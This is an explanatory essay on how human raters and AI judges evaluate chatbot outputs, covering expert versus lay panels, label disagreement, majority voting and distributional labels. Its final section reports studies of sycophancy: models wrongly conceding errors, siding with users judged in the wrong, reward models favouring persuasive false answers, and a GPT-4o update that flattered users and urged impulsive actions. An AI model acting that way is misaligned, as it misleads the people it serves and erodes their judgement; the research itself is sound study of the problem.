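| English to German | 1st, 4th, 10th | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |
| Chinese to English | 9th of 9 | 2nd, 7th | 1st, 2nd | 1st, 2nd |

Both groups of professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. The WMT raters did not, and for Chinese, the only human translation they rated came last. That comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise, because WMT used a different scale and its raters for German were researchers and translators rather than crowdworkers. The two middle columns are more informative, since crowdworkers and professionals used the same 0–6 scale. On the German texts, the crowd's averages for the ten translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals also rated each segment three times and the crowd only once, which makes the professionals'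 averages steadier but would not by itself move the human translations to the top.

Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check against the original. This preference may explain why the panels differed. For example, the professionals ranked third, and the crowd fifth, a German translation that linguists had produced by rewording an existing one as freely as they could. Most of the study's automatic metrics (programs that score translations) matched the professionals' error marks more closely than the WMT ratings did.

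Bilingual raters can still judge translations differently from professional translators. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues compared two professional translators with three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese and worked in an English-speaking country. All five ranked one human and two machine translations of 299 sentences. The professionals clearly preferred the human translation to the better machine translation, while the researchers' preference for it was not statistically significant. Agreement was low within both groups, but higher among the professionals (a kappa of 0.25, against 0.13 among the researchers).

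Experts also need enough context to judge well. In a second experiment, professional translators judged which version better conveyed the meaning of the original. When they saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose the human translation 52% of the time and the machine one 37% when they saw whole articles. Some mistranslations are visible only in context, so experts who see isolated sentences can miss them, as lay raters would.

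### Expert translation ratings in 2025

By the 2024 contest, machine translations had improved enough to complicate the result. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) had 13 professional translators judge a human translation and seven leading machine translations from English into Russian. The professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and marked 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for the contest's own raters. The professionals caught 90% of the errors that the contest's raters had marked, but those raters had caught only 21% of the errors that the professionals marked.

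Professional training explains only part of this difference. Popov and colleagues also used a group of in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need a degree or experience in translation. Using nearly the same form as the contest's raters, they spent 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34 errors per segment. They thus made up about two thirds of the gap between the contest raters' 0.65 errors and the professionals' 4.66, probably because they were more carefully selected and took more time than the contest's raters. The professionals used a more detailed form, so the remaining third may not be due to their training alone.

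The new ratings did not simply move the human translation up. Counting and weighting the errors, the contest's raters had put it first, but the professionals put it third, behind two machine systems. When the researchers averaged overall marks instead, the contest's raters had it third and the professionals had it first, by 0.07 points out of 100. The professionals' separate marks for accuracy and fluency explain how both results are possible:

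| | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 80.81 | 87.08 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |

The best machine translation systems were more faithful to the English than the human translator, who wrote better Russian. Which translation is best overall depends on how much each quality matters, and that differs between a contract and a novel. The professionals' expertise makes their marks for both qualities more trustworthy, but it doesn't determine how a particular client should weigh them.

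### Doctors, therapists and lay raters on chatbot answers

Direct comparisons of experts and lay raters on chatbot answers are newer and mostly small. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay raters judged all 90 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and gave ChatGPT the best marks for accuracy, completeness, appropriate urgency and low potential for harm. The lay raters liked all three about equally.

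A developer who had only the lay ratings would have concluded that the choice of chatbot hardly mattered. But the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, while lay raters judged whether answers were trustworthy, easy to understand and possible to act on. Chatbots can differ in accuracy but be equally easy to read, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the questions. Afolabi and colleagues describe the groups as "generally aligned". They also found that the ChatGPT answers physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay raters to understand, but that lay raters placed more trust in the Gemini answers physicians rated as more accurate.

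Lay raters also differ in what they expect from medical advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two chatbots, Max, which prescribed medication, and Verity, which declined to prescribe and recommended rest. Of the more educated participants, 64% preferred Verity, compared with 28% of the less educated. Several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had no value. At these rates, the majority label would favour Verity only if more than about 61% of the panel came from the more educated group. Recruiting a different panel could therefore change the label even though the medical merits of the two answers stayed the same.

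Experts and lay raters sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), Wang, Keedy and colleagues paired chatbot answers to 90 real questions with answers that licensed therapists had written on a public website. They asked 150 members of the public and 23 therapists to rate the answers, without mentioning that some came from chatbots. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers as clearer, more encouraging and more respectful. Because trained therapists shared the public's preference, the result is evidence against dismissing that preference as ignorance. It is weaker evidence that the chatbots gave better help, because the therapists' answers were message board posts, the ratings mostly concerned how the answers communicated, and the study did not track whether anyone improved. When asked where they would turn for support themselves, 74% of participants chose a human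 therapist.

An AI judge and an expert may agree for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell when a chatbot's medical answer left out information critical to a patient's safety. The judges did little better than guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. Every shared verdict would raise the judge's agreement score, even when the judge had missed the dangerous omission and objected to something else.

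### Trained writers and general readers

The largest of these comparisons, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), covers fiction and literary non-fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked graduates of American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. AI models did the same from written instructions and examples. In a second condition, the researchers first trained ChatGPT further on a particular author's complete works. A panel of 28 trained writers and a panel of 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

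The researchers report odds ratios, which correspond to these shares of choices in favour of the AI passage:

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, AI trained on the author | 58% | 70% |
| Style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Style, AI trained on the author | 74% | 80% |

When the AI had been given only instructions, the panels reached opposite verdicts on quality. An AI judge that sided with most general readers would therefore have ranked human and AI prose differently from the trained writers. After the AI received extra training, both panels preferred its prose, the general readers by a wider margin. This makes it unlikely that the trained writers were merely defending their profession. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed expert writers after what appears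 to be the same experiment and found that preferring AI writing had shaken the writers' confidence in their own taste.

The trained writers seem to have objected to particular habits of prose. They were much less likely to choose a passage that detection software identified as AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers penalised such passages far less. Further training of the AI models removed most of these habits, and the trained writers then largely stopped objecting.

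The trained writers were also more consistent with each other than the general readers were. On quality, with instructions-only AI, the writers had a kappa of 0.41 and the general readers 0.08. In SummEval, by contrast, the lay panel was highly consistent. Two panels of five general readers would often produce different majority labels, but the average across hundreds of readers is stable, and here it favoured the AI.

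In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to identify what different readers respond to. They combined five data sets, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, measured 17 features of each story, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. However, experts and lay readers had mostly read different stories, which may account for some of the difference.

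### Disagreement among experts

Experts often disagree with each other, so replacing a lay panel with experts is not a simple solution. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three professional linguists independently mark the errors in each of 600 Russian translations. On average, one linguist found 47% of the errors that another had marked, and 65% of the serious ones. When the researchers used the marked errors to decide which of two translations was better, one linguist's verdict matched another's 75% of the time. Evaluators without professional training matched the linguists 68% of the time. The training helped, but one expert's gold label would still often differ from another's.

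Disagreement is greater on questions that call for predictions and value judgements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues studied nine specialists in language technology and computing who scored patent-based business proposals on qualities including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers tried to adapt a small language model to reproduce each specialist's scores. Before adaptation, the model matched one specialist's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time, so an agreement score can evidently depend heavily on which expert the researchers choose.

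The specialists were also inconsistent when they rescored some proposals about three months later: only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Those percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are a rough indication at best. Lin and colleagues also asked the specialists to write down their criteria, but adding these to the information used to adapt the model usually made its predictions worse. The specialists may have followed rules they could not put into words, or reconstructed their reasons afterwards. The model may also have been too weak to use the criteria, since the researchers tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

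Averaged across different amounts of adaptation, the model matched the specialists' exact scores 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% of the time for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that a rater can judge technical validity largely from the proposal itself, while judging innovativeness requires outside knowledge and a view of what counts as new. These figures measure how well a model imitates experts, so they are only indirect evidence of how much experts disagree with one another.

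Experts can reach agreement by talking, or by looking at each other's answers, as the SummEval experts did when their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some may have noticed errors they had missed, and others may have deferred to a colleague. It is unclear from the higher alpha how much of each happened. Their final scores were also no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

### Questions on which expertise carries authority

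Experts may also want things that users don't. A physician may prefer the most complete answer even if a worried patient can't follow it, and a trained writer may dislike a cliché that most readers enjoy. If the product is for those readers, it is fair to question whether 28 trained writers should overrule 516 members of the public. A publisher who wants to know which passage would sell, for example, would do better to ask the public.

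Expertise carries the most authority when a question has an answer that doesn't depend on what the raters think, and training makes people better at finding it. Examples include whether a Russian translation means the same as the English original and whether a drug is dangerous at a given dose. On such questions, a lay majority has no special authority, even if it outvotes a competent expert. However, a qualification is only indirect evidence of competence.

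A patient can judge better than an expert whether an explanation was clear to them, and a test of what they understood would be better still. A Russian reader who knows no English can judge whether a translation from English reads naturally, but not whether it is accurate. A critic can report only their own enjoyment of a story. Business forecasts are harder to assign to either panel, because the future size of a market is a matter of fact, but experts in the technology may not be good at predicting it.

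Many rating tasks combine these questions by asking which answer is better. In the savings example, arithmetic gives the cost of a 24% debt, and a financial adviser can say whether any of the recommended funds is likely to earn more. The person who asked knows best whether the answer was understandable and its tone welcome, and how much cash they want to keep for emergencies. If a single vote covers everything, a friendly tone can make up for bad arithmetic, and neither the gold label nor the judge's agreement score will show this. Developers can avoid the problem by putting each question to the people equipped to answer it and keeping the ratings separate, as Popov and colleagues did with accuracy and fluency. They must then decide openly how much each rating counts.

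## Disagreement where no single label is right

Raters with the same training can still disagree about the same answer. The gold label usually records only the majority's choice, so a three-to-two vote produces the same label whatever caused the split. The cause matters because voting is a sensible remedy for only some kinds of disagreement.

### Slips, vague questions and differences in values

Suppose a chatbot writes that 17 × 24 = 398. Three of five raters mark this wrong and two mark it right. The correct product is 408, so the majority label is correct. The other two raters made a mistake and would change their labels if asked to redo the multiplication.

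Suppose a user asks for a "brief" explanation of inflation and gets 150 words. Three raters say the chatbot followed the instruction and two say it didn't. They disagree about how short "brief" is, and would have agreed if the user had asked for fewer than 100 words.

Finally, the chatbot tells a joke about a religious group. Three raters call it inoffensive and two call it offensive. All five understand the joke and know what "offensive" means, but they disagree about how much mocking a religion matters. Rereading the joke or asking a clearer question won't settle that.

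In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "error" only for differences between labels caused by things like lapses of attention, and calls the rest "human label variation". Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right. On this account, a majority label makes sense when raters judge whether a picture contains a bird, because people mostly agree, but often doesn't when they judge whether a comment is toxic.

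The causes can overlap. A rater might call the joke harmless because they missed a double meaning, which is a slip. A developer can also make a dispute about values look like a problem of wording by defining "offensive" in the instructions as "insulting people for their religion". All five raters may then give the same label, but only because the developer has settled the question for them.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. Raters who accept all three principles will still prefer different replies if they rank the principles differently, and a rater's choice between two replies doesn't alone show how they ranked the principles.

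Some evidence suggests that raters differ in stable ways. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), Chen, Hong and colleagues studied four people who had judged how pairs of sentences relate and explained each judgment. Agreement between any two of them was moderate, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.41. A program given one label and its explanation identified the rater 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 96% of the time when 50 of a rater's annotations were averaged together. Random errors would not produce such consistent differences. However, the program could also recognise raters by how they wrote, and a stable difference isn't always valid, because a rater can be consistently mistaken.

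### The case that disagreement is information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked online workers to label the relation between two medical terms in a sentence. In one sentence, antibiotics were described as the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another sentence was about people using DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on this one, because a reader has to infer what antibiotics do. The split shows that the second sentence is a poor example of either relation. A majority label discards that information, and a program trained on such labels learns from both sentences as if they were equally clear.

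Aroyo and Welty also argue that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines told raters to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington, D.C., in a sentence about her leaving the city.

Their most sweeping claim is that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. The experiments don't support this. Readers may help determine whether a sentence expresses a relation, but not whether a drug causes a disease. If consensus did determine truth, a dissenting minority would be wrong by definition, which is hard to reconcile with their defence of disagreement.

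The narrower claim, that disagreements between raters contain information worth keeping, has better support. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out that majority voting can make labels inconsistent. If one panel finds a phrase hateful and another doesn't, two posts containing it get opposite labels when each panel rates one, even though every rater was consistent.

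Researchers compared two models using 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had labelled as hate speech or not, with at least three raters for each post. They trained the first model on the majority labels. The second had a shared core and a separate output for each rater, and its final prediction was the majority of those outputs. The second model was better at predicting the real majority label, with an F1 of 59.5 out of 100 compared with 57.3. On this data, keeping the individual votes until the end therefore helped even when the only goal was to predict the majority. The second model's predicted splits also tracked the raters' actual disagreement more closely than standard measures of a model's confidence did.

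The results were weaker for emotions in Reddit posts, where *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of only 0.27 among raters. The model with a separate output for each rater scored higher on two of six emotions. After the researchers excluded raters with few labels, it scored higher on four, but the two models' ranges of scores largely overlapped. Modelling each rater therefore does not reliably improve predictions of the majority label. It was more consistently useful for showing where people disagree.

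### A judge with perfect agreement that fails 40% of users

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users want short answers and 40% want long ones. A judge that always prefers the short answer agrees with the majority of users on every item, so its agreement score is 100%. If the developer uses this judge to choose a chatbot, 40% of users will get shorter answers than they want.

A second judge could output "60% of users prefer the short answer". Its more likely choice is also the short answer, so it also scores 100%, but only this judge gives the developer a reason to serve the other 40%.

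In practice the gold labels would come from small panels. If five randomly chosen users vote on each item, the short answer wins the majority on 68% of items, so a judge that always picks it scores 68%. With 25 users per item, the same judge scores 85%, although the number of dissatisfied users hasn't changed.

A developer who knows how users are split still has to decide what the chatbot should do. If it gave short answers at random 60% of the time, it would match the split exactly but satisfy only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users, compared with 60% if it always gave short answers. Letting users choose would be much better, and it works for length because one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else's answer. But a moderator must either leave a public joke up or take it down for everyone, so users can't each choose.

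### Forced choices and rating indeterminacy

A single rater can also find more than one answer defensible. When asked whether a comment is toxic, for example, they may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, because they don't know the context or because "toxic" has no exact definition. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks force such a rater to pick one answer. The alternative is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set".

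The following example shows what a forced choice hides. It assumes that raters who accept both answers pick each one half the time when they have to choose:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 35% | 20% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 65% | 50% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 30% |
| Choose "toxic" when forced | 35% | 35% |
| Select "toxic" when allowed to select both | 35% | 50% |

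The forced choices are the same for both comments, so the comments look equally toxic. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic should keep Comment 1 and remove Comment 2. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices alone, however many raters take part, unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers apply. In this example, a clearly defined "maybe" option would be enough.

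Forcing raters to choose one answer affects the choice of judge because people and AI judges may resolve their doubts differently. Suppose a person and a judge both find a comment borderline, but the person gives the writer the benefit of the doubt and the judge errs on the side of caution. A forced choice counts this as a disagreement, although both would have selected the same two answers if allowed to choose more than one. A judge with a different view of the comment could happen to match the person's forced choice and get credit for agreeing.

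Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, measuring how often each would lead to the same decision as the human raters about whether to keep or remove an item. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when judged by agreement with forced choices. When judged by response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. In the conference version of the paper, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that standard validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those their method selected.

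The researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing data contained only forced choices. They had to assume how many raters who rejected a label in a forced choice would have accepted it if allowed to choose more than one, and they varied that number over the range they had measured in the AI judges. The toxicity result therefore shows how badly a ranking can go wrong under plausible assumptions, but not how often it happens. Checking this would take fairly little data, since 100 paired forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough in the simulations to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

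Response sets help most when the question is vague. They help less with the joke about religion, because a rater who finds it plainly offensive and one who finds it plainly harmless will each select only one answer, even when they are allowed to select both.

### May's theorem and the case for majority rule

On a question of values, voting can be defended as fair, but not by Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that one option is correct. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that meets a short list of conditions. The method must treat all voters alike and both options alike. A voter who moves towards an option must never make it lose, and one extra vote must be enough to break a tie.

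These conditions are hard to reject. If a theologian's vote on the joke counted twice, the method would not treat voters alike. If it took four votes out of five to call the joke offensive, the method would favour "not offensive". A developer who departs from majority rule has to explain why some people's values, or one of the verdicts, should count for more. Majority rule requires no such explanation, and it leaves the fewest possible voters on the losing side.

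But the theorem guarantees equal treatment only to those who vote, and raters are rarely a fair sample of the people a decision affects. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe research on aggression in gang-related tweets, in which people from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labelled tweets differently from graduate students. Few such people work on crowdwork platforms, and the other raters would outvote them. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, concludes that majority labels typically reflect a Western, white and male perspective. That presumably depends on who is recruited as well as on the voting rule.

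Better sampling would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the joke is about a group that makes up 10% of the population, and 80% of the group find it offensive, compared with 20% of everyone else. A random panel of five would include no one from the group 59% of the time. But even a representative panel of thousands would call the joke inoffensive, because only 26% of the population finds it offensive. Whether that is the right verdict depends on whether everyone should have an equal say about a joke aimed at a few. May's theorem can't prove that they should, because it assumes so from the start.

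Majority rule also gives no weight to how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one. A long answer wastes a minute of reading for each user who wanted a short one, while a short answer makes each user who wanted a long one spend three minutes searching elsewhere. Always giving short answers then wastes an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 minutes per user, and always giving long ones wastes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Minimising wasted time would therefore favour the minority's preference. But offence can't be measured in minutes, and raters asked how strongly they feel may use the scale differently or exaggerate to get their way, whereas nobody gains by misreporting their preference in a simple vote between two options.

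With three or more options, majority rule can fail to produce a winner at all. Take three replies to the tired user of Buyl and colleagues' example. One lists the possible causes accurately, another refers the user to a doctor and another offers reassurance. Three raters rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Accurate | Referral | Reassuring |
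| Rater 2 | Referral | Reassuring | Accurate |
| Rater 3 | Reassuring | Accurate | Referral |

Two of the three raters prefer the accurate reply to the referral, two prefer the referral to the reassuring reply, and two prefer the reassuring reply to the accurate one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each rater's own ranking is consistent. If the developer compares two replies and then compares the winner with the third, the third reply always wins.

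A reward model gives each reply a single score, and scores can't form a cycle, so it can match at most two of these three majority labels. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about combining people's rankings of three or more options. Unless one person dictates the outcome, no method can guarantee a consistent overall ranking that respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options based only on how people rank those two.

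Majority votes don't always produce cycles. If an odd number of raters disagree only about length, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, some answer will beat or tie with all the others. Cycles are harder to rule out when answers vary in several qualities at once, as chatbot answers usually do.

### Labels that preserve the split

One alternative to a majority label is a distributional label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. A judge can then learn to predict that share. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained small open models to do this by trial and error. The judge states a probability p that a rater will prefer answer B. It then receives the reward

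1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if a rater preferred B and 0 if the rater preferred A. Suppose B is the short answer that 60% of users want. A judge that says 100% earns 1 when it meets a user who prefers B and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. A judge that says 60% earns an average of 0.76, and no other probability earns more. Honest reporting of the split is therefore the best strategy, even though the judge sees only one vote at a time.

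The method is practical for developers who can't afford large panels. With the same total number of labels, training with it on 50,000 pairs with one label each worked better than conventional training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. For Google's Gemma 2 model, agreement with the majority also rose, from about 81% for the best untrained version to 87%, so training the judge to report the split did not reduce its agreement with the majority.

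The predicted shares were still imprecise. The typical (root-mean-square) error fell from about 33 percentage points with the best simple prompt to 28 after training, but rescaling an untrained judge's confidence gave 29. Part of the remaining error arises because each target share came from only ten votes. More importantly, those votes came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues told to adopt randomly chosen personas. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn a distribution of verdicts, but not that it can learn a human one. Chen and colleagues caution that persona descriptions can reduce people to stereotypes.

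Distributional labels also preserve raters' mistakes. Two of the five raters accepted 17 × 24 = 398, so a judge that matched their split would give a wrong answer a 40% chance of being right. Developers therefore need to remove errors before they treat the remaining split as a difference of opinion. This is easy for arithmetic, but Plank notes that researchers have largely overlooked the general problem of separating errors from real variation.

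### Choosing whose views count

A distribution describes a panel's opinions but doesn't determine whose opinions should decide the matter. Jury-style labels address this by fixing the panel's make-up in advance. For the joke, a developer might reserve seats for members of the religious group. At the rates given above, the expected vote turns against the joke once they hold more than half of the seats. The developer has to defend that share, but other people can see and dispute it. The make-up of an ordinary panel usually depends on who happened to sign up.

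A developer can try out different juries without recruiting new people by using a model with a separate output for each rater. The developer selects the raters for a jury, uses the model to predict their labels and counts the votes. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that an international platform could use one such model and adjust its predictions to local values.

The predictions depend on each rater's record of past labels. In the emotion data, 29 of the 82 raters had labelled fewer than 1,000 training examples, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present, so the model had no examples of when they would. Members of small groups are likely to have the shortest records, which would make their simulated votes the least reliable. Chen and colleagues also found that training a model on a person's past annotations imitated that person better than giving it examples or a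 written profile, which suggests that a description of a juror is a poor substitute for the juror's own labels.

All of these methods require the individual votes. Plank urges researchers to publish them, even if only for a small part of a data set, along with information about the raters where they can do so responsibly. Anyone with the votes can still compute the majority label, the full split or the verdict of a chosen jury.

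## Do raters reward agreement and flattery?

Raters might also prefer answers that tell users what they want to hear. The savings question shows why this is hard to detect. If the user adds, "I think investing would be smarter than paying off the card," an answer that begins "You're right" endorses an expensive mistake. If the user instead writes, "I think I should pay off the card first," the same opening is correct. Researchers therefore need to know whether the user was right as well as how often raters chose the agreeable answer.

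### Warranted agreement and sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correction or qualification. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as inappropriate agreement with users' claims, preferences or opinions of themselves. Sycophancy doesn't require a false statement of fact. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot that replies "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user by contradicting what they wrote.

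Whose conversation the rater is judging also matters. A crowdworker who compares two answers to a stranger's question gains nothing when an answer flatters the stranger, but may not know enough to notice the stranger's mistake. Someone who rates an answer to their own question knows the situation better, but may enjoy being told they were right. Preference data come from both kinds of rater. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts. For HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests themselves.

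### Misconceptions that the raters had not expressed

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study from Anthropic, tested five chatbots and found them easy to sway. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

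To see whether human labels encouraged this behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater preferred an answer. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too. The analysis adjusted for truthfulness but did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so part of the effect may come from agreement with users who were right.

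A second experiment dealt only with mistaken users. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three answers to each: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. For each misconception, five crowdworkers without internet access then chose between the sycophantic answer and the explained correction.

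The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction to the sycophantic answer, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Length and detail probably explain part of the 95% figure, because the brief correction was a bare contradiction compared with a polished argument.

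None of the crowdworkers had expressed the misconceptions they read about, so when they chose a sycophantic answer, they had more likely been persuaded by it than flattered. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one remedy, but this would help only on misconceptions where most raters already favour the truth.

### Advice about the user's own conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied people who had more reason to enjoy agreement. They first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

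The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether the researchers attributed it to a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The affirming version changed participants' answers as follows, relative to the critical version:

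| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones. A developer who used the quality ratings as labels would have favoured the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

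The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared an approving chatbot only with a disapproving one. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would probably prefer the first to the second even if they liked a balanced reply best. The researchers did not include a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

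It is also unclear how many participants needed correction. The researchers used a popular verdict to decide who was wrong in the imagined conflicts, although they got similar results with other human baselines. They deliberately asked for real conflicts that were ambiguous, and nobody established who was right in those. The critical chatbot must sometimes have condemned people who had done nothing wrong, and those people had good reason to rate it poorly.

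In a later letter in *Science* about the study, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement.

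### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

AI companies also collect judgments from users on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

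The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the incident, reports that before the release, OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. Some testers still found the model slightly "off", and their doubts turned out to be justified. But the update did well in A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users react to different versions, and OpenAI released it, giving more weight to the reactions of many users than to the doubts of a few testers.

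Users complained after the release, so the incident doesn't show that they simply want flattery. People may like one flattering answer but tire of the habit after a week, and a vote on a single answer can't record that. It is also unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because the explanation is OpenAI's own and the company had made several changes at once.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

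Other features can make an answer attractive without making it better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. These features are hard to separate from quality in ordinary data because a longer answer, for example, may also contain more information. So the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest the same. They produced 100 pairs of answers for each feature and took the majority vote of three raters on each pair. Four reward models and three AI judges assessed the same pairs.

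On average, the raters slightly disliked these features, which suggests that the models did not learn to favor them from the raters. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for the raters and +0.36 for the reward models. The reward models disagreed with the raters' majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while the raters chose it about half the time. The exception was list formatting, which the raters and reward models favored about equally.

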